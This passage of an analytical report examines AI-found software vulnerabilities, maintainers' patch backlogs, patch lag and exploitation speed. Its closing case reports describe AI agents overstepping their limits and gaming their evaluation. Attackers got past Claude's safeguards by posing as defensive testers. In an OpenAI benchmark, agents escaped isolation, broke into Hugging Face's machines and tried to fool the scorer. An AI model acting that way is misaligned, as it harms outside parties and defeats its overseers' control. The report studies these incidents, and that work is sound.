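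Comparing outputs with a correct patch raises the share to 93 per cent, but nobody has a correct patch for a flaw that AI has just found, so an expert has to read the code instead. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes this review as usually reliable but too laborious for the current backlog of vulnerabilities. A machine-checked proof could in principle replace some of it, but Shen et al. and Iranmanesh et al. tested their patches without trying to prove them correct.

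Many organisations still run older versions of programs. When maintainers adapt a fix for one of these versions, they do have a correct patch to compare with. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), an AI tool called PortGPT adapted 36 of 45 such fixes well enough to stop the exploit and pass the developers' test. It could not run the exploit or the test while it worked.

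## Field records: from reported flaw to released fix

In a controlled test, researchers can have an expert read every patch, but in practice a maintainer has to find time to check each report, fix the program and release the new version. The fullest public record of this work comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos to partners such as Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation to look for flaws in important software. It also searches open-source projects itself and reports the flaws it finds to their maintainers.

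### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard on its own open-source searches. These are its totals for 2 November 2026, with shares calculated from them.

| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
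| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 1.7% |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. The 37,966 candidates are therefore not all confirmed flaws, and most were never reported to maintainers. Maintainers have patched 629 of the 5,087 findings they received, or 12.4 per cent, which is a fairer measure of their response than the roughly 2 per cent of all candidates patched.

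Of the 5,087 findings sent to maintainers, the outside firms checked 1,862, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without an independent check. More than 4,000 other findings that the firms judged real haven't gone to maintainers. Some are duplicates or bugs that nobody is likely to fix, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

### What "fixed" means in the ledger

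The dashboard includes a ledger with 7,349 entries. Each entry begins as a *hash*, a digital fingerprint of a finding's details. Anthropic can publish the hash without revealing the flaw. When it later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the original. A match shows that Anthropic didn't rewrite the finding after publishing the hash, but not that the flaw is real.

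VulnCheck, a company that sells data on which vulnerabilities attackers use, has followed the ledger closely. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, counts 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. That leaves 5,276, which divide as follows:

- 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked fixed (92.2 per cent)
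- 193 not yet reported (3.7 per cent)
- 217 marked fixed (4.1 per cent)

Infosecurity Magazine (2026) says the 4,866 are almost 13 per cent of the 5,276, but they are almost 13 per cent of all 37,966 candidates. It says the 217 are less than 0.5 per cent of the candidates, but they are 0.57 per cent. It also describes all 5,276 as validated, although Anthropic sent most of them to maintainers without an independent check.

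The ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed, yet Anthropic says maintainers have patched 629. A flaw not marked as fixed can therefore be one that a maintainer has patched but Anthropic hasn't yet disclosed. Anthropic follows the industry custom of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first, so that users have time to update. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, likewise concludes that VulnCheck's criticism is partly sound and partly based on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers.

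The waiting period probably doesn't explain the whole difference of 412. Around the start of September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard already listed 421 flaws as patched. By 2 November those patches were all more than 45 days old, but the ledger still marked only 217 as fixed. Anthropic's policy allows extensions and exceptions, and Garrity found that the company had updated the ledger only in occasional batches. Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts for the rest of the difference.

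### Whether fixing has stalled

VulnCheck reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings after September but recorded only 15 more fixes in the ledger. Anthropic's own count of patched flaws rose by 208 over the same period. The May figures below come from Garrity's June analysis of the ledger and from the dashboard's first edition, which Coopersmith forwarded to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

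| | 22 May | About 1 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

By Anthropic's count, maintainers patched between 20 and 25 flaws a week in both periods, while new reports rose from about 50 a week to about 300. At that patching rate, the 4,458 reported flaws that remain would take almost four years to patch. Many of them won't need a patch, because the report is wrong, repeats another or describes something harmless.

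Most of the reports are also recent, so the 12.4 per cent understates the share that maintainers will eventually fix. The 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May are a better guide. Even if all 629 patches were for that batch, maintainers would have patched only 39 per cent of it in more than five months. The true share could be somewhat higher if Anthropic later withdrew some of the batch, or lower if some of the patches were for later reports. Much of the four to seven months' head start over open-weight models had therefore passed before maintainers had released fixes for even half of the first reports.

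The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* gives a more hopeful figure from May, an average of about two weeks to patch a serious flaw. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, and an average over patched flaws leaves out the ones that are slow to fix. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

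### Real, new and serious

Garrity also questions Anthropic's *true positive rate*, the share of reviewed findings that were real, which rose from 90.8 to 94.2 per cent while the ledger filled with duplicates and withdrawals. Anthropic's definitions resolve most of this objection. The rate covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it counts a duplicate as real because the bug exists even if someone has already reported it. A withdrawn entry isn't necessarily false either, since Anthropic withdraws and replaces an entry when it edits the details.

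So the 94.2 per cent is good evidence that the AI seldom reports a flaw that doesn't exist. It doesn't show how often maintainers learn something new from a report, and it leaves out the 3,225 findings that no firm checked. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 such unchecked reports. The total fell because Anthropic found that many of the findings it had sent to maintainers duplicated others it had sent, and it withdrew some more.

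Severity is more open to dispute. In the September data, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent of the same findings so highly. The outside firms' ratings were much closer to Claude's. By November, they matched exactly on 88 per cent of 1,868 findings. Maintainers know better than Claude or the firms how people use their program, and Anthropic accepts that they apply rules Claude doesn't have. But they may have a reason to rate a flaw low, since a serious one means more work and embarrassment.

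### The 129,000 flaws found by partners

The Times Leader editorial gives a much larger figure for Glasswing, more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and adds that Anthropic independently found thousands more. The partners found the 129,000 mainly in their own products and systems, whereas the ledger covers what Anthropic found in open-source projects. KIberblick explains that if Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, the flaw never enters the ledger. Nobody can therefore use Anthropic's 629 patches to work out what share of their 129,000 vulnerabilities the partners have fixed.

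The editorial doesn't explain who verified the 129,000 flaws. The figure is larger than the number of flaws published worldwide in the first ten months of 2026, so most of these flaws can't be public. Companies normally don't publish flaws they repair in their own online services, because users have nothing to install, but the flaws would also be unpublished if companies hadn't repaired them.

A few partners have given details. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July release and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found.

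These companies control their software and can pay people to repair it. This supports the distinction between a laboratory hardening its own systems and a society hardening shared software. But even a large bank needed a lot of human labour to act on one AI model's findings.

### Checking becomes the bottleneck

Before an outside firm reports a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write to the maintainer. Delay is a problem because 18 of the flaws Anthropic had revealed by September already had a patch when it reported them.

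Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that by 8 October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and confirmed about 6,000 by hand. The company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Over the next 25 days, the number of candidates grew by nearly 9,000, but the firms reviewed only a few hundred more.

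Anthropic's answer was the Open Source Security Scanner (OSS Scanner), announced that day. To join, a project sends Anthropic a description of itself and a test environment with no internet access. Anthropic's models search the code from time to time and email the maintainers a report on each suspected flaw, with steps for reproducing it and, where possible, a patch. The service is free, but no person at Anthropic reads the reports before they go out. Projects had made 116 applications by the announcement.

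Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a scanning service with some protections for maintainers. The service is meant for teams that already keep up with serious, checked reports. An unchecked report doesn't start the 90-day countdown to publication, and a project can leave at any time. Security testers examined 97 high and critical findings from an early version. Anthropic says 85 met its standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid.

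Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains a widely used encryption library, says Anthropic's vulnerability reports, including raw model output, are now as good as those written by people and sometimes better. About 18 months earlier, he had found AI reports appalling. He especially likes reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them right away.

Anthropic is also putting $35 million into a Defender Advantage Fund for open-source security, according to TNW (2026). The fund is meant to pay for patching, for automating it, and for designs that remove whole classes of flaw. The money comes as credits for using Anthropic's models, so it can pay for more AI-written patches but not for maintainers' time to read them.

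### Forty-five reports for curl

The data-transfer project curl was one of the first to describe its experience with the scanner. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg writes that an email arrived on 5 November 2026 with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic's models had rated one of the 45 medium severity and the other 44 low.

Early press accounts gave an interim result. Of the first 34 reports examined, the maintainers had decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and had confirmed six as low severity. Stenberg's later account covers all 45:

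| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A project that accepted the AI's patches without reading them would have become less secure.

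Stenberg still thinks the reports were of high quality, because 41 of the 45 identified real problems, but he complains that the AI labelled far too many of them vulnerabilities. Of the 45 reports, 80 per cent described bugs that were not vulnerabilities, compared with about 43 per cent of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026. Part of the increase comes from curl's decision to be stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

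This looks much worse than the test in which 85 of 97 findings met Anthropic's standard. But that test included only high and critical findings, while almost none of the findings curl received were rated above low. Curl had also been through two other AI searches that year. In the first, only one of five findings from Mythos turned out to be a vulnerability. In the second, a Trail of Bits engineer working with OpenAI produced 22 issues, one of which curl was treating as a confirmed vulnerability as of Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026. After those searches, the scanner may have had little left to find except trivial flaws, which is what defenders hope will eventually happen with all software.

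Even trivial flaws take time to handle. Someone had to turn the 45 very long reports into separate issues, which Stenberg spread over several days to spare his colleagues. A few of the AI's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote. Many of the bugs were so theoretical that no user had ever run into them. He says it would be reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this minor.

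The scanner was only one source of the maintainers' workload. Stenberg says that since spring 2026 curl has no longer received the invented reports that AI used to produce. It now has a harder problem, which he calls "high volume, high quality". The project can't ignore these reports because some describe real vulnerabilities. In October he wrote that all the key maintainers felt strained and overloaded.

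A flood of reports has led curl to give up some of the secrecy that protects its users before a fix is ready. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report low and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and repair them. More than 90 per cent of reports in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg admits that attackers will have slightly longer to use these flaws, and says he sees no way to avoid it.

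Stenberg can work on curl full time because a company supports him, and a core team helps him. A project that depends on one volunteer would probably cope worse. It might also receive fewer reports, since Anthropic mainly accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure.

Rewriting curl wouldn't remove most of the work. Two groups have used AI to translate it into the memory-safe language Rust, one of them for a claimed $8,600. By Stenberg's count, a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities curl had confirmed in 2026. The maintainers also made more than 200 bug fixes during the roughly three weeks the translation took, and the Rust version has none of them.

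### Who does the checking elsewhere

Google has run a comparable service, OSS-Fuzz, since 2016. It was the model for Anthropic's scanner and looks for crashes by fuzzing. Software can record a crash, but the scanner's reports also include an argument about why a bug matters for security, which a person has to weigh. For now, Google's engineers also check CodeMender's patches for these projects.

The partnership between OpenAI and Trail of Bits also has paid engineers review the AI's findings before they reach the maintainer. Curl's maintainers still received 22 issues, only one of which was a confirmed vulnerability at the time of writing, so an engineer's review doesn't remove all the extra work. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot filtered much more strictly, sending maintainers only a small fraction of its raw findings.

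A programme can have its own staff check findings before sending them, as GitHub and Microsoft did, or send more findings and leave the checking to maintainers, as the OSS Scanner does. Filtering reduces the work for volunteer maintainers, but real flaws wait in a queue, and an attacker with a similar model may find them first. Sending everything gets the flaws to maintainers, but helps only if they have time to read the reports. Letting each project choose is a sensible compromise, as long as declining doesn't count against a project.

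### A hundred thousand published flaws

A flaw gets a public number when someone enters it in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Hendrix and Faler write that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. VulnCheck found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442. Anthropic's dashboard shows 230 CVE records because it counts only findings in the ledger.

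AI may explain more of the increase than the small share suggests, because other people use AI to search too. Stenberg says that every one of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved it to some extent. Most of the flaws were probably there before anyone listed them, so the doubling doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous. Trivial flaws also inflate the total. Stenberg explains that if curl refuses to assign a number to a real but minor vulnerability, the finder can appeal and someone else will issue one.

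People disagree about whether the flood is nearly over. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs in November that it had peaked. Days later Jason Clinton, a deputy security chief at Anthropic, predicted that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away. Torvalds has direct experience of one very large project. Clinton's employer has access to new models before the public does, and it also sells them.

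### Labour for volunteers, or old flaws repaired at last

Garrity concludes that Glasswing is shifting work onto the maintainers it promised to help. He doesn't dispute that AI is good at finding vulnerabilities. Finding them now takes little effort, but judging and repairing them still takes the time of the same few people, who don't profit from the software. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells help with deciding which vulnerabilities to ignore. But the slow growth in patches, the duplicate reports and Stenberg's account all support it.

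The Times Leader editorial finds cause for "guarded optimism" in the same large number of reported flaws. Many of them had gone undetected for years, and each repair makes the software safer for everyone who updates it. AI is also quickly getting better at writing patches, so fixes may catch up with reports. Maintainers released fixes for 629 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. One would also expect a backlog in the first months after a new tool exposes decades of mistakes.

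The record so far gives some support to the defenders' reading when a company owns the software and can pay to repair it. It fits the critics' reading better for open-source projects, because weekly patches stayed about the same while reports grew sixfold. That could change if AI reduces the work needed for each fix.

A record that grouped reports by month could show whether the critics or the defenders are right. It would cover the flaws that maintainers themselves rated high or critical, and give the share from each month that had a released fix after 30, 90 and 180 days. If the critics are right, that share will fall from one month's reports to the next. If the defenders are right, it will hold steady or rise, and later searches of the same old code with better models will find fewer serious flaws each time.

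Anthropic's ledger already includes some of the dates and severity ratings needed for such a record. Anthropic would need to add the patches it counts but hasn't revealed, and explain why maintainers rejected some reports. Glasswing's partners would have to publish how many of the 129,000 flaws they have fixed, using the same definitions. Maintainers would also have to log their hours, including those spent on reports that led to no fix. If handling a confirmed flaw takes a maintainer ten hours today but only two hours next year, the same volunteers could handle five times as many flaws in the same amount of time.

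## Field records: how slowly patches are installed and how fast flaws are used

The fixes that maintainers release, including the 629 in Project Glasswing's count, protect only the people who install them. They can also put everyone else at greater risk, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and caused more than $4 billion in losses. The *patch-lag objection* is that using AI to find and fix more flaws could leave organisations that are slow to install patches worse off. How serious this is depends on how long they take to install a patch and how soon attackers use the flaw.

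### How long owners take

The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches looks at how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had listed as already used by attackers. CyberScoop reports that the organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. According to Blizine (2026), the organisations partly fixed another 58 per cent and left 16 per cent unfixed.

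The 43-day median probably leaves out the slowest cases. If organisations had fully fixed only a quarter of the flaws, the median can cover only that quarter.

Security Point Break (2026) reports that organisations fixed 63.7 million instances (an instance is roughly one flaw on one system) in 2025, about 30 per cent more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew by 78 per cent, from 296 million to 527 million. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that these data predate the surge in AI-assisted research by attackers. The workload has since grown. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 high and critical flaws published by notable organisations in July 2026, roughly five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos.

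Moody's, the credit-rating company, found a longer delay. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, in data from February 2026, the median time to patch flaws that attackers were known to use was 87 days, only 20 days less than the 107 for other flaws. Moody's and Verizon may count differently, so the increase from Verizon's 43 days to Moody's 87 doesn't necessarily mean patching has slowed.

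Some machines never get a patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. People who ran affected web servers could install the simple fix quickly. But manufacturers had also built those servers into firewalls and industrial controls. Their customers had to wait weeks for a new version, and never got one if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

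### How soon attackers use a flaw

Attackers are usually much faster. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. Attacks began three days after disclosure on average, and 71 per cent began within a week. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers used between late 2024 and mid-2026, based on attacks that the company's software recorded on real servers. Attackers used 36 per cent of these flaws within a day of publication, another 27 per cent within a week and another 22 per cent within a month. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, but their figures are fairly close.

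These figures cover only the minority of flaws that attackers used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines both disclosures and attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July. Google saw attackers use only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

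VulnCheck found a higher rate, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*. Attackers had used 1.3 per cent of the flaws discovered by AI, the same rate as for other flaws. The two companies measure different things, but on either figure nearly 99 per cent of flaws have not been used in any known attack. Comparing three days with 43 therefore does not show that attackers exploit every flaw before it is patched.

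But the number of flaws attackers use is growing. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). That is about 18 a month, up from 10.5. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. The rest were *n-days*, flaws that already had a patch, which rose from about 2.5 a month to seven on these rounded figures. Patch lag matters most for n-days, because owners could have installed a fix before the attacks began.

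Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws that attackers used in 2025, up from 71 the year before, so the increase began before the AI models of 2026. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to turn patches into exploits, but it hasn't established this.

Google describes one case in which Hacktron AI, a research agent meant for defence, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that attackers then used. One group used it within four days of the flaw's publication, and five more within a week. Critics could reasonably say that announcing the flaw helped these attackers, but if the AI hadn't found it, the attackers might have found it themselves later, when there was no patch.

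Keeping a flaw secret doesn't always work. In October 2026 a researcher used AI to find severe flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that a cloud company detected an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patch came out. New methods of attack appeared within hours of the patch.

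### How many machines are still open

Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining unpatched machines every 30 days. The share still unpatched after *t* days is then 0.5<sup>*t*/30</sup>. If attacks begin on day 5, 89 per cent of the machines are still unpatched. The table shows how this share changes if owners patch faster or slower.

| Days owners take to patch half the remaining machines | Still open on day 1 | Still open on day 5 | Still open on day 30 |
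|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 63% | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| 7 | 91% | 61% | 5% |
| 30 | 98% | 89% | 50% |
| 87 | 99% | 96% | 79% |

When owners patch this slowly, faster attacks make little difference. If owners patch half the remaining machines every 30 days and attacks begin on day 5, the average machine is exposed to attack for about 39 days. If AI lets attackers begin on day 1, that rises to 42 days. If attacks still begin on day 5 but owners patch twice as fast, it falls to 17 days.

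The formula assumes that owners patch at a steady rate. In practice, careful owners may patch in the first few days while others never do, in which case the share of unpatched machines falls quickly and then levels off. The first attack may also come from a single group with a few chosen targets, in which case most of the machines still unpatched on day 5 won't be broken into that day.

Defenders could concentrate on the few flaws that attackers use. Microsoft's July 2026 patch release covered 622 flaws, and attackers were already using two of them (Ullrich, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*). Bitsight co-founder Stephen Boyer says security teams "will not and cannot get to everything" and advises them to start with flaws that attackers are exploiting and that affect systems the team has (IT Brew, 2026, *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*).

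This is good advice, but it doesn't solve the problem. CISA already lists the flaws attackers are using, and organisations still fully fixed only 26 per cent of them. CISA also adds a flaw only after an attack, by which time an intruder may already be inside. When attackers were exploiting Citrix's NetScaler products in September, Charles Carmakal of the security company Mandiant told customers to look for a break-in before installing the patch, warning that the patch alone might not remove the intruder.

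### Organisations that fall behind

Murphy and Stone describe companies such as Google as *leading-edge* organisations, which take attacks seriously and can change their systems quickly. *Trailing-edge* organisations run old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. A British government survey they cite found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

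They argue that many of these organisations have escaped serious attacks because few attackers bothered with them. Like Zhuo and colleagues, they expect AI to change this by making attacks cheaper. They add that police could sometimes identify attackers by their habits and reused tools, but attacks using AI leave fewer of these clues. Attacks can also start sooner. One of the two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, giving it only the flaws' published descriptions and the programs' records of code changes.

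In March 2017 Equifax learned of a severe flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications. Its staff finished patching within days but missed one old application. Intruders got in through that application in May, went unnoticed for 76 days and stole records on about 148 million Americans. The 58 per cent of flaws that organisations only partly fixed in Verizon's study could therefore still be dangerous, since an attacker may need only one system that was missed.

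AI might have found Equifax's forgotten application by keeping an up-to-date list of everything on the network. Murphy and Stone doubt that trailing-edge organisations will adopt such tools quickly, because each must adapt them to its own mix of systems. They also think AI that writes patches faster will help these organisations less than people expect, because many attacks succeed long after a patch is available.

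Their forecast of a sharp rise in attacks dates from 2025, and the evidence so far is mixed. More attacks on n-days are what one would expect if AI makes patches easier to exploit. But Pogorelec reports that the AI-driven surge in exploitation hadn't arrived by the third quarter of 2026. Neither figure measures how many organisations attackers hit with each flaw, which is mainly what the forecast is about.

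### When the patch causes the damage

Owners sometimes have good reasons to delay a patch. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that many systems need rigorous testing before a change to avoid disrupting operations. Several American outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether organisations had begun to patch too hastily, and Hendrix and Faler cite a Wall Street Journal report to suggest that the rush to patch was causing failures.

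The table gives the causes stated by companies and officials, as reported in WFTV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, which carries an Associated Press report, and Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks*.

| Date | Outage | Stated cause | Link to security patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A hidden defect in a network fix, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity | Possible, but Microsoft didn't say what the fix was for |
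| 13 November | American air traffic control | Old, overloaded equipment | None established |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | None established |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | Unclear |
| 17 November | NSA's internal network | Scheduled routine maintenance | An official blamed patching |

The NSA case is the only one directly linked to patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems hadn't come back up properly after the PHP patches, and that this had happened at the NSA. HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* reports his remark and adds that patching PHP caused some limited outages elsewhere. Clayton's account and the agency's could both be true, since routine maintenance can include installing patches.

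The air traffic failure did far more damage, but nothing reported so far connects it with hurried security work. Protos' *LIVE* (2026) gives a router installed by a contractor as the main suspected cause. Microsoft said that AI and agents hadn't caused its outage, but this doesn't rule out a security patch written by people. The week's outages are therefore weak evidence that hurried patching has become a common cause of failures, though the NSA case shows that hurried patching can take down an important system.

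Even a small risk of failure adds up when there are many patches. Suppose a hospital receives 600 patches, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking something. Installing them all immediately would cause three failures on average. At Google's rate, attackers would use one or two of the 600 flaws. A break-in could do much more harm than a failed update, so the hospital should quickly patch any flaw that attackers are using, but it has a good reason to test the other patches first.

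### Getting fixes to people sooner

Manufacturers can install updates automatically, so owners don't have to remember them. They can send a patch to 1 per cent of machines first and wait a day to see whether those keep working. Automatic updates don't help with old products that have no manufacturer left, or with medical devices whose changes need approval.

Hosted services avoid most of the delay. When a company that runs email for its customers patches its own servers, all of the customers are protected without installing anything. Companies seldom publish such repairs, so public records of patch lag miss much of the software that gets fixed fastest. Murphy and Stone also say that cloud services consistently get fixed faster than software that customers run themselves.

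But one mistake can then affect a huge number of customers at once. Microsoft 365 was disrupted for nearly 24 hours in November, and Protos mentions reports of trouble from more than 90 countries and territories.

Organisations that can't patch a machine yet can try to shield it, as Shirudo does inside the Linux kernel. CrowdSec sends blocking rules, known as *virtual patches*, to hundreds of thousands of servers. In the example where 89 per cent of machines are still open on day 5, suppose owners shield 60 per cent of those machines and each shield stops 80 per cent of attacks. An attack on a randomly chosen machine would then succeed 46 per cent of the time instead of 89. Attackers may find a variant that the rule doesn't recognise, so owners still need to install the real patch.

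Google expects AI to eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but says the transition creates "a critical window of risk" (deSouza, 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*). Automatic updates and shields could shorten that window for many organisations. They would be least help to those without the money or staff to set them up, which are the ones Murphy and Stone worry about most.

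### One laboratory and everyone else

An AI laboratory that hardens its own systems can avoid much of the delay in patching, and it can accept an hour's outage more easily than a hospital can. If it patches half of its remaining unpatched machines every 12 hours, about 0.1 per cent will remain unpatched after five days. It can also fix flaws in its own code without publishing anything for attackers to study.

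Even so, 0.1 per cent of 10,000 machines is ten, and the intruders at Equifax needed only one forgotten application. A laboratory may also have to wait for a slow supplier. Fast patching does nothing about an unknown zero-day, and zero-days made up about 11 of the 18 flaws that attackers used each month in 2026. The laboratory still needs other defences around its model weights, but patch lag is a weak argument against using AI to find and fix its flaws.

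The objection is much stronger against hardening the world's software, where thousands of manufacturers and administrators have to act on each fix. Many will take months to do so, and some never will. Until they do, a published patch may help attackers more than it helps them.

It still makes sense to look for flaws if attackers will soon have AI that can find the same ones, because owners can use the defenders' short head start only if someone gives them a patch. But a larger share of the money should go to installing the fixes. Brundage's plan would give $1 billion of its $2.4 billion to the people who defend infrastructure. Because owners take months to install the fixes that already exist, that work probably deserves at least half of the money.

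## Case reports: AI agents in real attacks and in security tests

Google recorded attackers using more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, but its records don't show whether AI did any of the work. Reports of individual cases sometimes show this.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by telling Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

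The campaign shows that attackers were already using AI for most of the labour in 2025, but it's unclear how much they gained, since a well-staffed group might have broken into the same organisations by hand. Anthropic could describe the campaign because the spies used a model on its servers. It would have no record of attackers who ran an open-weight model on their own machines.

### A test that became an attack

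In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the benchmark's 898 tasks, an AI agent has to break into a program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be very persistent. OpenAI switched off its *cyber classifiers*, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. It ran the agents in isolated environments, but they could still reach a shared service that they installed software from.

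According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks, and found login details that some of its users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied private data and four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines.

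OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. An alert on 27 June led its staff to agents passing messages through the shared service, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing three days later. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

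OpenAI then let in two investigators from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents therefore looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

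The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. They had worked out how to generate the secret strings days earlier, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those strings. But the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

### Agents that knew the limits

The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified vulnerability, and one agent noted in its recorded reasoning that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion that the models may not have thought of their actions as cheating. METR found one agent that refused to join the attack on the grounds that the attack was malicious. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using the stolen access.

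OpenAI found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. The research model's attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common over part of its training.

The break-in is strong evidence that the skill defenders want can't be separated from the skill to attack. The agents found unknown flaws in widely used software and used them in the attack. Project Glasswing pays for finding the same kind of flaws. OpenAI later reported the flaws to the software's maker, JFrog, and helped it check the patches.

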